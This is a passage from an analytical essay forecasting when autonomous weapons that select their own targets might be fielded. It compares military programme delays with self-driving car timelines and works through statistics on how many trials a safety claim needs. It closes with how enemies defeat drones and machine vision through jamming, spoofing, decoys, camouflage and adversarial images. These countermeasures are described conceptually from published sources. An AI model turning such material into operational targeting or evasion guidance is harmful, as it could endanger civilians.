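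The Pentagon may already have met the aircraft goal if one-way attack drones count. In 2026 it delivered more than 1,300 of them to the Middle East for what it calls deep strike, probably more than the number of crewed aircraft that anyone would put in that category. But these drones destroy themselves on impact, and Congress was surely thinking of reusable aircraft. Even if the drones count, the goal took about 2.5 times as long to meet as planned.

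### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle is a better test of the technology, because engineers were building a particular machine to a schedule. A plan from January 2019 called for light, medium and heavy versions that would scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. Soldiers in a nearby vehicle would control them, and the Army hoped better software would eventually let one soldier run several. The Army did not want the robots to choose targets; "We don't want the machine deciding," a general said in the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*.

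In 2020 the Army ordered four light prototypes and four medium ones. Two years later it started a new competition for a single version instead, with more than $900 million budgeted for development between fiscal 2023 and 2029. It planned to decide on production in fiscal 2027 and equip a first unit in fiscal 2028.

The driving software was a constant problem. In the spring of 2024, the Army tested an autonomy package on supply trucks in Saudi Arabia. Army engineers had been developing the package for more than 12 years, and it was the planned core of the new vehicle's software. The trucks ran on highways at reduced speed, with escort vehicles and a safety operator behind each wheel. According to Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach* (2024), the software classified speed bumps and bridges as obstacles, and the trucks stopped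 or dropped out of automatic mode.

That failure reflects the Army's software more than the difficulty of the task. Commercial robotaxis were already carrying paying passengers through San Francisco, and Aurora's driverless trucks were about a year away. Industry sources, most of them anonymous, complained to Breaking Defense that the Army was ignoring better commercial products. Don Burnette of Kodiak Robotics had made the same argument in 2023, and Kodiak was one of four companies with contracts to supply navigation software for a parallel effort.

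But the commercial products also disappointed off the road. After an off-road software assessment in June 2024, an official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy" (Congressional Research Service, *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*, 2025). The Army had a competing product, so its officials were not neutral, but the remark contradicts Burnette's claim that American highways are as demanding as anything an Army vehicle faces. In November the general in charge of the programme conceded that the technology was "not that great" and needed many interventions by soldiers, which are the military equivalent of disengagements (Minadeo, *Army Robotic Combat Vehicle faces a challenge on two fronts*, 2024).

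The Army stopped developing the vehicle in May 2025. Officials objected to relying on a single supplier and to paying almost $3 million for each vehicle. Three months later the Army began a replacement effort capped at $650,000 per vehicle, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

The 2028 date for the original vehicle, like Cruise's 2019 launch date, can no longer be met. If the prediction was that the Army would equip a unit with some robotic combat vehicle by the end of fiscal 2028, almost two years remain, but the start has been slow. The Pentagon scheduled a joint demonstration of ground robots for October 2026 in North Dakota (Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*). In November it was only beginning to use ground robots more widely, and many American models were more complicated than the cheap ones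 Ukraine buys, according to Croxton (2026), in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*.

There is some evidence of technical progress. A manager at the Army's research laboratory reported that its vehicles can now drive themselves through dense vegetation at operational speeds (U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy*). That would be a real advance on 2024, but the manager was describing the laboratory's own research and gave no figure for how often a person had to step in.

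### Replicator and its successors

Replicator was supposed to show that the Pentagon could move faster. Hicks announced it on 28 August 2023, promising to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems in several domains within 18 to 24 months, which meant by August 2025 at the latest. Her team had already checked that suitable machines existed or were nearly ready, and that about $500 million a year could pay for them. Early choices included the Switchblade 600, a drone that loiters before it strikes, and Anduril's Altius-600.

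The Pentagon missed its Replicator target, and had fielded only hundreds of systems by the deadline, according to a former defense official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). MeriTalk reported that thousands more were on contract. The exact count is secret, and so is the Pentagon inspector general's evaluation of whether the first systems met the needs of commanders in the Pacific, so outsiders cannot tell how well the software performed. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's larger purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, and that it succeeded. They may be right, but a forecaster has to judge the programme by its fielding target, because that target had a deadline.

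The Pentagon then gave the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, with less than two years to deliver, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by WJBC. In November 2026 the department announced that another new office had delivered more than 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East that year. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of these are defences against enemy drones, which makes the total less impressive for this purpose. The rest are 1,300 one-way attack drones and about 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

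The Drone Dominance Program, the largest American purchase of small attack drones, aims to acquire more than 200,000 by 2027. Companies compete in trials called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the drones, and the best performers win orders. After the first trial, eleven companies were to deliver 22,320 drones within four and a half months. More than five months later, they had delivered 13,440, or 60 per cent, and some of those were still awaiting inspection. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, suspects a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts, since American law rules out the cheap Chinese ones.

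The drones' range improved quickly. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 per cent flew 10 kilometres. In the second, a few months later, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. However, range does not show how well software chooses targets, and the officials' summary does not report how often any software picked the wrong object.

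Whether the Pentagon has since met Replicator's target depends on which drones count. If any small attack drone counts, the Pentagon had certainly received thousands by late August 2026, three years after the announcement, and the ratio is at most 1.5. If the drones must be autonomous, as Hicks promised, the public record does not show whether the Pentagon has met the target, and the ratio is above 1.6 unless it did so in secret.

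| Goal | Set | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | October 2000 | 2010 | Not met, unless one-way drones count | Above 2.5, or about 2.5 |
| One third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | October 2000 | 2015 | Not met | Above 1.7 |
| Thousands of Replicator systems | August 2023 | August 2025 | Hundreds on time, thousands later if any attack drone counts | Between 1.0 and 1.5, or possibly above 1.6 |
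| First unit with the Robotic Combat Vehicle | By March 2024 | Fiscal 2028 | Army stopped development in 2025 | Never |

Even with the lenient score for Replicator, the median for the four goals is at least 2.1, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 for the car predictions. This difference means little, because two of the four goals come from the same law and all four are famous partly because they went badly. The military can also be quick when the product already exists. Hicks and Sherman point to the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan, which used only proven technology and had an almost unlimited budget. These cases give no reason to correct military promises less than car companies' promises.

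None of the four goals required a machine to select its own targets, so the ratios measure delays in driving, buying and manufacturing. They leave out any extra time needed to make target selection reliable and get it approved.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience is the best argument against applying a long delay to every military use of AI. The country's most common attack drone is a small aircraft that an operator flies by watching its video feed. These drones often lose their radio link as they descend towards the target, and terminal guidance is meant to solve that problem. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it even after the link fails.

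Ukrainian units were using such drones in combat by 2024. In a March 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones in total, or about one in 200. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. These figures cover purchases and planned deliveries, so they do not show how many guided drones flew in combat. Current use is probably well above the 2024 level, because Ukraine's total output of aerial drones has grown to more than 7 million in 2026, according to Washington Monthly (2026).

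Bondar reported that autonomous navigation in the final approach raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If each drone has the same independent chance p of hitting, a unit needs an average of 1/p drones per hit. At the midpoints of those ranges, that is 6.7 drones at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

Other figures suggest a smaller gain. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units were hitting their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent. The official predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80 per cent. That would be an eightfold improvement for a new pilot at 10 per cent, but only 1.6-fold for a unit at 50 per cent.

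These numbers come from the Ukrainian side of the war, where officials want foreign support and developers want orders, and none comes from a published controlled trial. It is also unclear whether the rates with and without guidance count drones in the same way. A drone that is shot down halfway never locks on. If the rate for guided drones includes only those whose operators marked a target, while the rate for ordinary drones includes every launch, the comparison has the same fault as comparing every robotaxi scrape with only the human drivers' crashes that were reported to police. Still, armies have kept ordering the kits, so they probably help, even if the fivefold improvement is overstated.

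A hit rate also does not measure how well software selects targets, which an autonomous weapon has to do. With terminal guidance, a person finds the target, decides that it is legitimate and commits the drone to the attack. The software only has to keep tracking the target. If 80 per cent of drones hit, the other 20 per cent are mostly misses, and a forecaster cannot use either figure to estimate how often software working alone would choose a civilian bus as its target.

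People still selected the targets in most attacks in 2026, with Russia's disputed V2U the closest to an exception. Ukraine shows that an army at war can field a narrow autonomous function quickly and in large numbers. It has not yet shown the same for target selection, despite having a strong reason to try.

### Air, sea and ground

Within Ukraine too, ground robots have lagged behind aircraft. Washington Monthly gives an annual goal of 50,000 ground robots, compared with the 7 million aerial drones. But the number of military units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May 2026, according to War on the Rocks. In February, Ukrainian forces used robots and drones to clear a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk without sending in any soldiers (CEPA). Most ground robots do support work, such as carrying supplies and helping engineers, and soldiers typically steer them by remote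 control.

In 2000, Congress asked for remotely controlled vehicles, but the American programme tried to build a ten-ton armoured vehicle that could eventually drive itself. Ukraine has shown that an army can use thousands of unmanned ground vehicles without solving autonomous driving, if it accepts small, cheap machines and frequent losses.

Terrain explains much of the gap. A drone at a hundred metres meets few obstacles and can usually fly straight to a set of coordinates. A boat on open water also has plenty of room, and obstacles are usually visible well in advance. A ground vehicle has to keep finding a passable route. Breaking Defense attributes the slow progress of ground robots to trees and buildings, and to reluctance to put autonomous weapons where people live.

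City streets are crowded, but much about them helps driving software. Lanes and kerbs show where a car may go, traffic rules make other drivers fairly predictable, and companies can map the streets in advance. Most of that help is missing off the road. Tall grass may be harmless or may hide a ditch, and last week's track may now be mud or a crater. DARPA listed dust, darkness and bad weather among the conditions that can make autonomous off-road driving intractable at useful speeds.

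Autonomous weapons can travel more easily by air or sea than over land, but this doesn't help them decide what to attack. A drone above a village still has to tell an army lorry from a farmer's, often from a small, shaky image. Ships are easier to pick out against open water, although a fishing boat near a warship presents the same problem. Aerial drones can therefore spread by the million while autonomous target selection on land remains rare.

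### Which military tasks resemble city driving

The delay in self-driving cars should apply most directly to tasks that, like city driving, require both perceiving a cluttered scene and acting in it without a person's approval.

| Military task | How it compares with city driving | What it implies for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Flying or sailing to fixed coordinates | Much easier, with few obstacles | Already routine, so the cars' delay is irrelevant |
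| Steering onto a target that a person has picked | Easier, because the software tracks one known object | In use since 2024; buying and production set the pace |
| Hauling supplies by road behind the front | Very similar, and commercial software should transfer | The cars' remaining delay may be small |
| Driving across country | Fewer people about, but no lanes, rules or reliable map | The cars' delay is probably too short |
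| Selecting vehicles or people to attack on land | Similar in perception, without the map and the traffic rules | The cars' delay is a minimum |

The military is most likely to catch up quickly in road supply. Cross-country driving needs a longer estimate, but an army can accept more failures there than a robotaxi company can in San Francisco. When a supply robot gets stuck in an empty field, the army usually loses only a delivery and perhaps the machine.

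The milestone in this forecast belongs in the last row of the table. The weapon would probably fly, so it would avoid the trouble that stopped the Robotic Combat Vehicle. The Drone Dominance deliveries suggest that building enough of these weapons would not take long. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about whether the software can choose targets reliably enough for the Pentagon to approve it.

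## Working out how many trials a safety claim needs

Before approving a weapon that selects its own targets, the Pentagon will want to know how often it attacks the wrong thing. A manufacturer might report 100 trials without such a mistake, but a weapon that errs once in every 50 attacks would still have a 13 per cent chance of producing the same record. The number of trials needed depends on the error rate that the manufacturer claims.

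### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same probability, p, of ending in an error, and that the result of one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of n trials in a row without an error is then (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below p, testers need so many clean trials that a weapon with an error rate of exactly p would get through them all only 5 per cent of the time:

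(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

A single error raises the number by more than half. Testers then have to include both ways in which a bad weapon could do this well, by making no errors or exactly one. If m stands for n × p, the average number of errors that a weapon with error rate p would make, the condition for small p is

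e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05,

which gives m ≈ 4.74, or about 4.7/p trials. Each further error adds another term to the sum.

| Errors seen | Trials needed | For an error rate below 1 in 1,000 | Miles needed to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 3,000 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 4,740 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 6,300 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/p | 7,750 | 711 million |

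A weapon has to be much better than the limit, p, to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is half of p, it will get through 3/p trials without an error only 22 per cent of the time. Even at a tenth of p, it will fail about one time in four. Testers also have to fix the number of trials in advance, because a manufacturer that restarts the count after every failure will eventually pass by luck.

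### RAND's 275 million miles

The last column of the table applies the rule to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial and calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test driving before releasing them.

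At more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet can cover that distance in about 16 months. It had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026 and must have passed 275 million within days. But its record does not meet RAND's condition, because people have died in crashes involving its cars.

A pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025 was the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, according to NBC Bay Area. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and another car then hit him (Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026)). A third death came after the June cut-off, in August 2026, when a car in Dallas struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

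Waymo does not appear to have caused any of these deaths. Counting zero deaths for that reason would make the comparison with human drivers unfair, because the human figure includes deaths in crashes that careful drivers did nothing to cause. Waymo needs about 578 million miles to make RAND's claim with two deaths, and about 711 million with three.

The record doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than people either. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley safety researcher who divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by then by its two fatal crashes. He got one per 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. But with only two crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. If there were no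 more fatal crashes before the end of June 2026, the same calculation gives one per 136 million miles, which is better than the average. Raifman's comparison also repeats the mismatch between crashes and crashed vehicles, which makes Waymo's record look worse than it is.

Raifman and Waymo agree that Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to support a clear conclusion about deaths. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that it would take around 2 billion miles.

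Stronger claims need far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that its death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate. They used the normal distribution (the bell curve), which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected is inaccurate when crashes are few. For cars that are 80 per cent safer than people, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million that even a perfect record requires. The formula is reasonable for small improvements, where there would be many crashes to count, but it fails for the large improvements that Waymo reports.

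### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo's most impressive figure, the 95 per cent reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death, rests on very few events. Waymo gives the difference as 55 crashes, or 94.8 per cent before rounding, so the two numbers behind it are

expected crashes = 55 ÷ 0.948 ≈ 58, and actual crashes = 58 − 55 = 3.

The city figures imply that two of the three happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. There were none in almost 97 million miles in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

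A count of three crashes could easily have been one or six by chance. The exact Poisson interval, which Waymo also uses, allows for this. For three crashes, it runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the true average were 0.6, three or more crashes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 8.8, three or fewer would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time.

| | Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Miles per crash | Reduction from 58 |
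|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 0.6 | 438 million | 99% |
| Observed | 3 | 90 million | 95% |
| Upper end | 8.8 | 31 million | 85% |

Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than people do, and chance cannot explain the difference. But their true rate is uncertain by a factor of 14. The insurers counted 64 police-reportable crashes, for which the same method gives an interval of 49 to 82, a factor of only 1.7. A forecaster should trust that Waymo is better than average drivers at avoiding serious crashes, but not rely on the 95 per cent figure.

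The count also depends on police reports. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a report confirms the severity, and it marks the status as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. An earlier edition, with data to December 2025, gave a reduction of 92 per cent, or 35 crashes (Waymo), which also works out at three serious crashes. The percentage reduction apparently grew because Waymo added about 100 million miles and no confirmed serious crashes. At its earlier crash rate, it would have no confirmed serious crashes over that distance about 17 per cent of the time, so the larger reduction is no evidence that the software improved.

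### How many trials weapons get

To show that a weapon's wrongful engagement rate is below, say, 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. A trial counts only if the weapon has a real chance to make the mistake, such as when a bus is near the target tank. A thousand flights over a range with nothing on it but a tank would show almost nothing about wrongful engagements.

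Published tests of American weapons involve far fewer trials. FlightGlobal reports that the AARGM-ER, a missile that homes in on radars, had three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal 2025, one of which succeeded. The Missile Defense Agency ran 24 tests in fiscal 2022, including simulations, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Says Top Missile Defense Challenge Is Using Realistic Threat Stand-Ins*. In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. All of them worked as intended, and the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, then took the bomb off its oversight list (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*). On their own, 14 successes in 14 attempts show only that the failure rate is below about 19 per cent, but the office presumably relied on earlier tests as well.

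These weapons are expensive, and their tests measure whether they work, not whether they choose the right target. Small drones make 3,000 trials much more practical. The trials don't need warheads, so testers can fly the same drone repeatedly and record what it would have attacked. Ten drones that each make ten runs a day would finish in a month. Even if every trial destroyed a drone, 3,000 is only 1.5 per cent of the 200,000 the Pentagon wants from the Drone Dominance Program.

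Finding people to design and check the trials may be harder. According to DOT&E's annual report, the Pentagon's testers already lacked the facilities, tools and expertise in January 2025 to evaluate major weapons against AI and other new technologies (Bertuca's *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (2025)). That May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. Cummings complains that the government has significantly reduced its AI testing workforce. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that the drive to field weapons faster could outpace DOT&E's ability to catch problems beforehand (Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026)).

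A smaller test office could delay approvals, but under present policy it seems more likely to lead the Pentagon to approve weapons on less evidence. DOT&E expects to begin the AARGM-ER's main operational tests only after the missile has entered service. Waymo didn't wait for statistical proof either. It had driven about 65,000 driverless miles in the Phoenix area by September 2020, less than 0.025% of RAND's minimum, and opened its service to the public the next month. The Pentagon may therefore field a weapon before it has completed 3,000 clean trials, so fielding alone is not evidence that it has completed them.

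### Why 3,000 clean trials may not be enough

The rule of three assumes that the weapon stays the same throughout the trials. But software changes often, and an update can introduce errors as well as fix them. Koopman told Zipper that robotaxi companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo combines the data from all its software releases because separate figures would be too imprecise. It replies that it tests every major update in simulation and on the road before release.

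Restarting the count with each software release matters more when the event is rare. Human drivers would have about one serious crash per 4.7 million miles in Waymo's cities, so a new release needs 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is better. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than a month, but it would need 16 months to show the same for deaths. A weapon that gets new software every month would need 3,000 new trials each time, and an army in a fast-moving war is unlikely to run them.

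A new theatre of war also weakens the earlier evidence. Waymo's first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta included no serious crashes, against about 1.2 expected for human drivers (Waymo). But human drivers would also have none about 30 per cent of the time over that distance, so that result alone is almost no evidence of a lower rate. Less serious crashes were better evidence because they were frequent enough to show a clear reduction. Weapons testers could similarly count near misses, such as a drone that briefly locks onto a bus before rejecting it.

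New surroundings can expose new faults too. In June 2026, after more than 200 million driverless miles, Waymo recalled cars that might drive at speed into construction zones on freeways (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). A month earlier, it had recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Its long record on city streets had given little indication of either fault. For military systems, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, recommend that tests represent the "depth, breadth, and complexity" of the intended surroundings as far as practical. Passing 3,000 trials in the Nevada desert would not meet that standard for a weapon intended for use in a Baltic village in winter.

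Trials on the same day are rarely independent. If a drone flies past the same lorry 30 times in the same light, the 30 results will be very similar. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With 3,000 trials in groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 3,000 ÷ 6.8, or about 440. If all of them are clean, they show an error rate below about 1 in 150, not 1 in 1,000. The correlation here is only an example, but testers can reduce the problem by changing the targets, weather and approach between runs.

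The rule also assumes that testers notice every error. On a test range they can, because they placed the targets. In war, an army can miss errors because an attack drone destroys itself, its video may cut out before impact, and the wreckage is often in enemy territory. If the army learns of only half of its wrongful engagements, it needs 6,000 attacks without a known error to make the same claim, and it will seldom know what fraction it has missed. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, must report their crashes, and the other driver or the police may report them too.

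Outsiders also face secrecy. The best public source on American weapons trials is the yearly summary from the test office, DOT&E, most recently its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office has removed links to annual reports going back 25 years, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has archived them. A forecaster may learn that a weapon "met requirements" without learning how many trials it had or what the requirements were.

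### Simulation, test ranges and other evidence

Simulation can provide more trials, because a computer can run a million attacks overnight and vary the weather, terrain and targets each time. Cummings objects that simulation alone may never reveal hidden failures, such as the two largest groups of self-driving crashes, which became apparent only on real streets.

If 1 per cent of real encounters involve something that the simulator leaves out, such as an unusual farm vehicle, and the weapon attacks wrongly in half of them, its true error rate is at least 5 in 1,000, even if it makes no mistakes in a million simulated attacks. More runs make the estimate for the simulated world more precise, but they don't correct for what the simulator leaves out.

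Waymo replies that simulation can begin with real events. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Engineers did not have to imagine these situations, so the method partly answers Cummings's objection. It still can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, because the sample consists of crashes that people had.

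Few people defend relying on simulation alone. Kalra and Paddock recommended it as a supplement to road tests, along with pilot projects and rules that change as evidence arrives. In missile defence, DOT&E wants simulations whose limits are well understood and documented, and more realistic stand-ins for enemy missiles in physical tests. Testers can check a simulator by repeating a few hundred of its scenarios outdoors. If the weapon behaves differently there, the simulated results should carry little weight.

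Cummings recommends physical test ranges and suggests that public-private partnerships could help pay for them. Ranges add real dust, glare and sensor faults, which a simulator may model badly. But her evidence comes from public streets, where strangers did things nobody had planned. Testers choose what goes on a range, so they can miss an unusual farm vehicle just as programmers can. Ranges are therefore better than simulation at exposing sensor failures, but only somewhat better at exposing failures to anticipate people.

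Bayesian methods reduce the number of new trials needed by counting earlier ones. If a forecaster starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, it again takes about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is 95 per cent likely to be below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the previous version of the weapon had 2,000 clean trials, and the forecaster gives each of them half the weight of a new one. They count as 1,000, which leaves 2,000 to run. With full weight, only 1,000 would remain. Choosing the weight means judging how much the software and the surroundings have changed, and a manufacturer has an interest in choosing a high one.

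Wartime use supplies the most realistic evidence, but its outcomes are the hardest to check. An army could partly solve this by running target-selection software on drones that people still fly, without letting it control them. The software would record what it would have attacked, and analysts would compare this with the operator's choice. That comparison is imperfect because operators make mistakes too. They also mostly fly where they expect to find the enemy, so the recordings would include few civilians. Flights over roads well behind the army's own front line would add more. Analysts would know that there were no legitimate targets there, and could count every vehicle the software selected as an error.

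## Allowing for enemies and deception

Trials predict a weapon's error rate only if they resemble the situations it will face in service. Robotaxi companies come close to meeting this condition because they test on the streets where they later carry passengers, and hardly anyone there is trying to make the cars crash. An enemy, however, looks for situations in which a weapon fails and creates more of them. An error rate that was accurate at the end of testing can therefore be far too low in the first week of a war.

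### How an enemy changes the average

A crash rate is an average over easy and hard situations, and it depends on how often each kind occurs. The same is true of a weapon's error rate. Suppose that a weapon's software chooses wrongly 0.5 per cent of the time in 98 per cent of situations and 25 per cent of the time in the other 2 per cent. Its overall error rate is

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 25% = 0.49% + 0.5% ≈ 1%.

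The enemy learns what the hard situations are and arranges for them to make up 60 per cent of all encounters. The error rate becomes

0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 25% = 0.2% + 15% ≈ 15%.

The same software now makes 15 times as many mistakes. The figures are invented, and 60 per cent may be too high a share for hard situations, because a real enemy has to pay for every decoy and jammer. But even at 10 per cent, the error rate roughly triples, to 3 per cent.

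The example also shows why ordinary experience helps a weapon less than it helps a car. If engineers halve the error rate in the easy situations, the overall rate falls from 0.99 to 0.75 per cent in peacetime, but only from 15.2 to 15.1 per cent under attack. To keep the overall rate at 1 per cent under attack, they would have to cut the error rate in the hard situations from 25 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

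Forecasters should therefore ask for separate error rates for easy and hard situations, so they can calculate the average for any mix of the two. A single error rate from 3,000 trials in the peacetime mix would include only about 60 hard situations. Even separate rates don't cover tricks that nobody has tried yet.

### Jamming and false signals

Jamming means transmitting radio signals that drown out the ones a weapon needs from its operator or from navigation satellites. Spoofing means sending false signals that the weapon accepts as real. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade uses both against Russian drones.

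The effect of jamming depends on how the drone is programmed to respond when it loses the signal. Some drones fly on, while others return to the last place where reception was good. The brigade exploited that second response by switching its jammer on and off, which kept a drone circling until it ran out of fuel. For a time, the unit could also pose as the operator and order a drone to reconnect. The drone then disconnected from its real operator, failed to find a new one and fell. Both methods exploited features meant to save the drone. The account comes from the unit itself and includes no success rate, although its maps show Russian drones taking detours after the equipment arrived.

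*Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that leaked US documents give Russian jamming of position signals as a possible reason some American guided bombs missed in Ukraine.

This can cause wrongful engagements even though it doesn't interfere with the software that recognises targets. A commander might approve an autonomous weapon for an area because no civilians are there. If false signals send it to the next village, it will search for targets among civilian vehicles, and even a small error rate per vehicle could kill civilians.

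### Decoys and disguise

An enemy can use decoys that look like targets, or disguise real targets as something harmless. Houthi forces in Yemen have disguised uncrewed boats that attack ships in the Red Sea. Some were fishing boats, and some carried dummies in place of a crew. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies how a port could detect such boats when its camera software labels them as ordinary traffic.

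The proposed defence compares the camera's label with the boat's movement on radar, because an attacker can repaint a boat but must still bring it to the port. To test this, Reifschneider took recorded tracks of harmless vessels and replaced the end of each with a simulated attack. When boats labelled as recreational headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, a check on how fast they were approaching it flagged 94 to 95 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent for a check on speed alone.

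An attacker can stay below both limits by approaching slowly. From 6 nautical miles, the approach would have to take at least 31 minutes, at an average closing speed of under 12 knots, which ought to give the port time to react. But a boat that seems to be passing and then turns late may give the port about a minute's warning.

These checks also raised false alarms on 12.3 per cent of harmless recreational traffic. That may be tolerable when an alarm only prompts a person to look, but an autonomous weapon that treated each alarm as permission to attack would fire at about one in eight of the harmless boats it assessed. Stricter criteria for an alarm would spare more of these boats but let more disguised attackers through. Defenders face this trade-off when an enemy hides among civilians, whereas a robotaxi never faces a similar one from other drivers.

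Decoys on land have become more relevant as drones have gained terminal guidance. In the LB.ua interview *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Stopping development is no longer possible", 2026), Maksym Savanevskyi of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law discusses dummy targets as an answer to AI guidance, which jamming may affect less. There are no good public figures for how often dummies fool current software. A weapon that attacks a dummy hits nothing of value to civilians, but the enemy can place dummies close to people and buildings that the weapon should avoid.

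### Camouflage

Camouflaging vehicles with branches and netting still works against machine vision. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately the detector identifies and locates vehicles.

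The researchers, most of them at the Dutch defence institute TNO, also tried to fix the problem by using an image-editing model to add artificial camouflage to their training photographs and then retraining the detector.

| Test photographs | Ordinary training | With artificial camouflage added |
|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covering | 75.4 | 70.9 |
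| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 |

The remedy recovered about 44 per cent of the loss. It did not improve detection of vehicles under multi-spectral covering, a specialised military material that the editing model rarely drew convincingly. Training the editing model on real examples of that covering raised the score for it to 79.8, but the overall score for camouflaged vehicles was then only 64.9. Preparing for one kind of camouflage can therefore leave a detector less ready for another. Cut branches, which cost nothing, lowered the original detector's score the most.

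The test was easier than combat in one respect, because the photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, with the vehicle plainly visible. A drone filming from above at a distance would also have to find the vehicle. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, such as a Leopard 2 and a T-90, which matters a great deal when one belongs to an ally. But it was trained on only 360 photographs, so a well-funded weapons programme should do better.

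### Images altered to mislead software

Neural networks have a further weakness that people mostly don't share. An attacker can calculate a pattern, called an adversarial example, that makes a network miss an object or mislabel it, then print it on a sticker or paint it on a vehicle. The attacker may know the network's inner workings (a white-box attack) or may have to develop the pattern on other software and hope it also works on the target network (a black-box attack). In April 2020 DARPA asked for ideas on fooling machine vision without access to the network or its training data, according to FlightGlobal (2020).

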